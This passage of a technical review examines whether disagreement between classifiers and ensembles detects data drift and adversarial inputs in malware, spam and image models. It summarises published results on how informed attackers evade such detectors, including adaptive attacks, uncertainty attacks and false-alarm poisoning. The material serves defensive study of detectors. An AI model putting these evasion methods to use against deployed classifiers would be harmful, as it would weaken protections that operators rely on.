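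The simulated attacks can't help distinguish between them either, because the simulation changes feature values directly rather than changing real emails or web pages. In the simulation, the number of JavaScript objects can fall without the length of the JavaScript falling too.

### Copying a genuine input whole

Some attackers don't need to know which features matter. A bot that replays a recording of a real person's mouse movements has legitimate values in all 26 features, hidden or not. The two classifiers would agree that it is human, and its adversarial margin density would be close to zero.

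Whether this works depends on the task. A copy of a harmless email contains no scam, so a spammer has to change something. But an attacker may be able to keep most of a genuine input and add a malicious part, as in the attacks that put malicious content inside legitimate PDFs. Hiding half of PDFrate's features would help only if the added part changed some of the hidden ones.

Features the attacker can't change are more dependable than features the attacker doesn't know about, because they still work if the attacker learns about them. An operator could reasonably build the hidden classifier from features that are hard to change and unrelated to the visible ones, instead of dividing the features by informativeness alone.

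### Later tests by others

The same research group devised adversarial margin density, the simulated attacks and Predict-Detect, and there seems to be no independent replication of the whole system. Legitimate inputs never change in the group's simulated streams, so the results don't show how often ordinary drift would make the public and hidden classifiers disagree. For example, a new version of popular web software could affect the hidden features of thousands of legitimate pages at once.

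Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) ran the closest independent test, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They paired a neural network that classifies malware with a separate drift detector, and assumed an analyst would inspect the 500 files the detector ranked as most unusual. An attack succeeded only if the network classified the malware as benign and the file was not among those 500. The attackers knew a tenth of the training data. To keep the Windows programs working, they could change only 17 of 2,381 features.

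One of the two detectors, CADE, measures how far a file lies from the centre of the nearest known class. Larger changes generally made attacks more successful against the network alone. When attacks also had to evade CADE, increasing changes that were already large could reduce success, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. The other detector, Transcendent, relies on distance from a decision boundary, and large changes could work well against it. Such a detector treats a file far from the boundary as typical of its class even if it is unlike any real member, a weakness the disagreement region shares.

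Neither detector used hidden features, so the study doesn't test Predict-Detect. It supports the broader idea that a second model with a different purpose can catch attacks that fool the first. It also suggests that this could work without hiding features, if the second model measures familiarity instead of confidence.

An attacker may also try to trigger false alarms. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection Under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* considers attackers who inject false data that imitates drift, while Sethi and Kantardzic left attempts to mislead retraining for future work. In Predict-Detect, the operator has to obtain a batch of labels after each false warning. If the false data also lowers measured accuracy, the operator may retrain with a new split of the features, exposing some that were hidden.

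## Does disagreement also expose adversarial inputs to neural networks?

Disagreement among neural networks is a useful sign that an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar, but it protects poorly against an attacker who knows about the detector. People often confuse these two claims, partly because the same detector can do well in one kind of test and badly in the other.

Adversarial examples are usually images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but that a neural network assigns to the wrong class. The attacker doesn't have to find and change a few informative features, as they would to make a PDF file evasive.

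### Unfamiliar inputs

In the Detectron experiments, networks trained to disagree were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary ensemble.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) tests this kind of training on satellite images. It compares pairs of ensembles that differ only in whether training rewarded the members for disagreeing about blurred images. The measure is the chance that an ensemble assigns higher uncertainty to an image from an unfamiliar collection than to a familiar one. Rewarding disagreement raised this chance by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points for one type of network and by 0.5 to 0.8 points for another. The gains are small but appeared in all four comparisons.

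Nobody had altered those satellite images to make the networks agree. An attacker can do exactly that.

### Small changes to every feature

Image classifiers combine thousands of weak features, whereas a single feature of a PDF file can reveal a lot about it. One pixel reveals almost nothing about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, has 3,072 features, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has three colour values.

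Suppose a linear classifier gives each of these features, measured from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Crossing its margin requires a score change of 2, so an attacker who moves features across their full range must change at least 200 of them. But an attacker who moves every feature by a small amount δ, each in the more helpful direction, changes the score by

3,072 × 0.01 × δ

This reaches 2 when δ is about 0.065, or 17 steps on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255.

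Giving each member half the features doesn't help. If a member has a weight of 0.02 on each of its 1,536 features, the same δ changes its score by the same amount. When the members' weights for each feature have the same sign, their scores all cross the boundary together and the vote never splits. The limit Levine and Feizi proved also becomes useless, because every subset now contains a changed feature and the vote share can shift by as much as 1.

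Spreading weight evenly protects against large changes to a few features, but it can make matters worse when every feature can change. If each feature can move by δ, the score changes by δ times the sum of the absolute weights, regardless of how evenly they are spread. A classifier with a single weight of 2 would have a much smaller sum, and the attacker would have to move that one feature across its full range.

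Most experiments on disagreement use images. Text is different because an attacker usually replaces whole words. But one replacement can alter many of a network's internal features, because the network converts each word into a long list of numbers and combines them with the numbers for the surrounding words.

### Networks that fail together

An adversarial example built against one network often transfers, meaning that it also fools another network, even one with a different design and different training data. Separately trained networks might still disagree on such an example if they relied on different patterns in the pixels.

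Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured how often images altered to fool one network also fool another, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tried the altered images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it required larger changes to the images. The average distance from the originals, defined as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, was 5.1, compared with 2.05 for attacks that only had to fool the network they targeted.

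Disagreement therefore still makes attacks harder. An attacker must change more features to evade a feature-based ensemble without making its classifiers disagree, and must change an image more to fool several networks at once. However, the larger change to the image may still be invisible to people.

Transfer matters so much because voting relies on members failing independently. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if models fail independently on an altered input, the chance that their majority fails falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. If an attack has a 30% chance of fooling each network, independently of the others, the majority of 5 networks fails 16% of the time and the majority of 21 fails 2.6% of the time. A clean crossing at θ = 0.5 requires fooling at least 16 of the 21, which has a chance of about one in 60,000.

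If the networks always fail together, all these figures go back to 30%. The paper extends its result to weakly correlated models, but an attacker who searches for one change that fools every network is trying to make them fail together.

### Comparing a network with simpler models

Comparing a network with very different kinds of models is one way to reduce transfer. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) trained simple classifiers, such as decision trees, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, to imitate an image network's predictions. These surrogates used the raw pixels, a summary of the edges in the image, or the network's own internal features.

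Feldsar and colleagues tried three rules for flagging an image. The first flags it when a surrogate predicts a different class from the network, the second when the two models' class probabilities differ too much, and the third when a surrogate's confidence is too low. They combined surrogates by voting and aimed to flag about 5% of unaltered images. The standard tests covered 23 attack settings. In a further test on 100 images, the attacker had full knowledge of the network and knew the surrogates' type and settings, but had to train copies of them on similar data.

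| Rule | MNIST, standard attacks detected | MNIST, informed attacks detected | CIFAR-10, standard attacks detected | CIFAR-10, informed attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different class | 91% | 74% | 76% | 69% |
| Distant probabilities | 92% | 17% | 88% | 51% |
| Low confidence | 89% | 89% | 82% | 72% |

The standard results are good, with false alarms between 2% and 7%. But the views were hard to keep separate on CIFAR-10. Surrogates that used the raw photographs were too inaccurate, so Feldsar and colleagues had to give them the network's internal features. The different-class rule then caught only 20% to 56% of the attacks from one strong family, compared with about 89% on MNIST, where it used raw pixels. An attack that alters the network's internal features also alters the input to any surrogate that uses them.

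Combining the different-class and low-confidence rules worked better on CIFAR-10. The paper gives a detection rate of 98.26%, but its two summary scores for the same test both imply 93.25%.

Feldsar and colleagues conclude that informed attacks did not reduce detection significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 92% to 17%. The better results are also uncertain, because a stronger search might have found more ways past the detector. The attacker could not examine the real surrogates and used a search that relied only on the models' outputs. Against the low-confidence rule on MNIST, searches used almost exactly 10,000 queries on average, which suggests that most reached a limit.

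### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten published detectors. Six were significantly less effective than previously believed even against attackers who made no attempt to avoid them. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all ten.

One of the ten detectors closely resembles an ensemble. It uses dropout, running the same network many times with a different random set of internal units switched off each time. If the predictions vary too much, the detector flags the image. It caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know evaded it 98% of the time.

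In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt at an informed attack, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They succeeded after choosing a better objective for the attack. A detector can therefore look robust because its evaluators chose a poor attack, even if they designed the attack to target it.

Attackers had to change images more to evade the dropout detector. The average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was becoming noticeable, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where it remained invisible. The images also had to fool many random versions of the network at once, which made them likely to transfer. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten defences not completely broken, and suggested that randomised detectors might work if someone found a way to eliminate transfer.

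Later work on ensembles reached similar conclusions. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) examines ensembles in which each network receives a differently transformed version of the image. The transformed versions are equivalent to feature views, but the ensembles were not as robust as expected against attacks designed for them. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, report that most ensemble methods remain vulnerable to such attacks. Ensembles whose members learn different groupings of the classes did better, though they do not stop attacks reliably. In these ensembles, each class has its own pattern of answers, so a few wrong answers need not change the result.

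### Different resolutions and layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave a network several copies of each image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise and shifts. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers in a way that limits the influence of any one overconfident layer.

They did this because the layers disagree under attack. When an altered picture of a dog makes the final layer predict "car", the intermediate layers still mostly predict "dog". Fort and Lakshminarayanan used this disagreement to correct the prediction instead of flagging the image. They tested the method with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. They reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

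In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the model with the published code and attacked 100 test images from each collection.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Attacks designed for this defence | 11% | 14% |

The randomness and the method of combining layers had made it hard for AutoAttack to find which changes to the input would help the attack. The model was still vulnerable, and attacks built against a simpler version of it also worked on the full one. So the layers disagreed when an attack targeted only the final answer, but attacks that accounted for the whole design could usually fool the combination.

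*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a serious error in the re-evaluation's original code allowed the attack to make changes of up to 160 steps instead of 8. The figures above come from the corrected version by Zhang and colleagues. In Fort's preliminary test, a stronger model attacked within the proper limit kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is better than 14% but less than half of what AutoAttack had suggested.

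Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, the audience agreed with the model that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. This is a fair objection to counting every changed prediction as a failure, but the evidence for it is limited to two images and a short list of possible answers.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

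Attackers can also target the measure of uncertainty. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack called ACE that makes a network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. ACE leaves every predicted class unchanged, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it.

They tested ACE on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using an ensemble of five networks with an accuracy of 77.6%. They ranked the predictions by confidence and averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off, which gave 6.4% before the attack. Changing colours by at most about 1.3 steps out of 255 raised this average to 18% when the attacker worked out the changes using other types of network, and to 28% when the attacker used the same type. When they attacked a single network with full knowledge of it, almost all of the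 fifth of predictions it was most confident in were wrong.

Larger ensembles resisted the attack better. The attacker needs to know the correct answers or have a good substitute for them. Galil and El-Yaniv measured an ensemble's confidence by averaging its members' probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how much the members' votes changed.

Still, the attack suggests a risk for drift detection. An attacker could repeatedly move correctly classified inputs towards the boundary, which could raise margin density without causing any errors. Each time, MD3 would issue a warning and the operator would pay for a batch of labels, only to find that accuracy had not dropped.

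### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, flagging an altered image is at most a factor of two easier than working out what it originally showed, measured by the size of the attack that can be handled.

Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every version within a distance ε of it, either gives the correct label or rejects the version. If the detector rejects a version within ε/2 of the original, we can search everything within ε/2 of that version for an image the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is in range. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector labels it correctly. The detector and the search together form a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, although the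 search may take impractically long.

The proof works for any proper distance, including the number of changed features, so it also applies to the disagreement region. If 21 members that use separate sets of features unanimously classify an input as malicious, their majority stays correct after any 10 feature changes. If θ is 0.91, a 20-to-1 split counts as uncertain, so the ensemble either flags or correctly labels the input after any 20 changes. This is twice as many changes, but the operator has to treat an input as suspicious whenever one member disagrees.

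Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 detectors. Twelve of the claims implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One detector's reported results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks of a size at which the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims could still be true, because the implied classifier could be very slow. But Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to gain that much robustness from extra computing time, and the developers had mostly tested their detectors against fixed lists of attacks.

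Results from methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, and one detector had one of 37% for changes of up to 8.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to propose detectors based on inconsistency. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) look for it between the layers of a single network. They train small models to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the last intermediate layer, and treat large errors concentrated in a few layers as suspicious. To motivate the design, they compared images with attacked and harmlessly altered copies. The difference between original and copy grew abnormally between two layers for 88% of the attacked copies and 4% of the harmlessly altered ones. These figures are not the detector's detection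 and false-alarm rates, because a deployed detector has no original to compare with. They also tested the detector against attacks that adapt to it, a test missing from many earlier proposals.

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, also count features, but inside the network. Their detector compares an image's internal features with the average for each class in two ways. One comparison is sensitive to small changes spread over many features, and the other counts the features that differ by a large amount. The detector flags the image if the two comparisons give different closest classes. The idea is that an attacker who can alter the image only by a limited amount can cause many small changes in the features or a few large ones, but not enough of both.

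Li and Shoukry prove that this works under certain conditions, including that no internal feature changes by more than 3/16 of its original value and that the classes are far enough apart. An attacker doesn't have to keep changes within the feature limit. In tests on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of the images it flagged were attacks. On a harder collection with more classes, it caught 94% of attacks, and 71% of flagged images were attacks. If half the test images were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of clean images in CIFAR-10 and 38% in the harder collection.

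*USAD* (2026) combines several statistics based on uncertainty. In one set of tests, its two main statistics had detection rates between 97.5% and 100% against five standard attacks. *AMDS* (2026) applies disagreement among six classifiers of different types to network intrusion detection. High detection rates against standard attacks are encouraging, but they may not hold against attacks designed for a specific detector. The dropout detector also had a high rate on CIFAR-10 before anyone designed an attack for it.

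Disagreement can also help during training. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered by an attack, paired with their correct labels. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes a variant for ensembles in which each network focuses more on altered images that the other networks classify differently.

Zhang and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only purely empirical defence that has held up. The other defences they recognise offer guarantees, either by proving limits on how an attack can affect a network or by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The voting method resembles a disagreement detector, but its guarantee covers every attack up to a stated size, even if the attacker knows how the method works.
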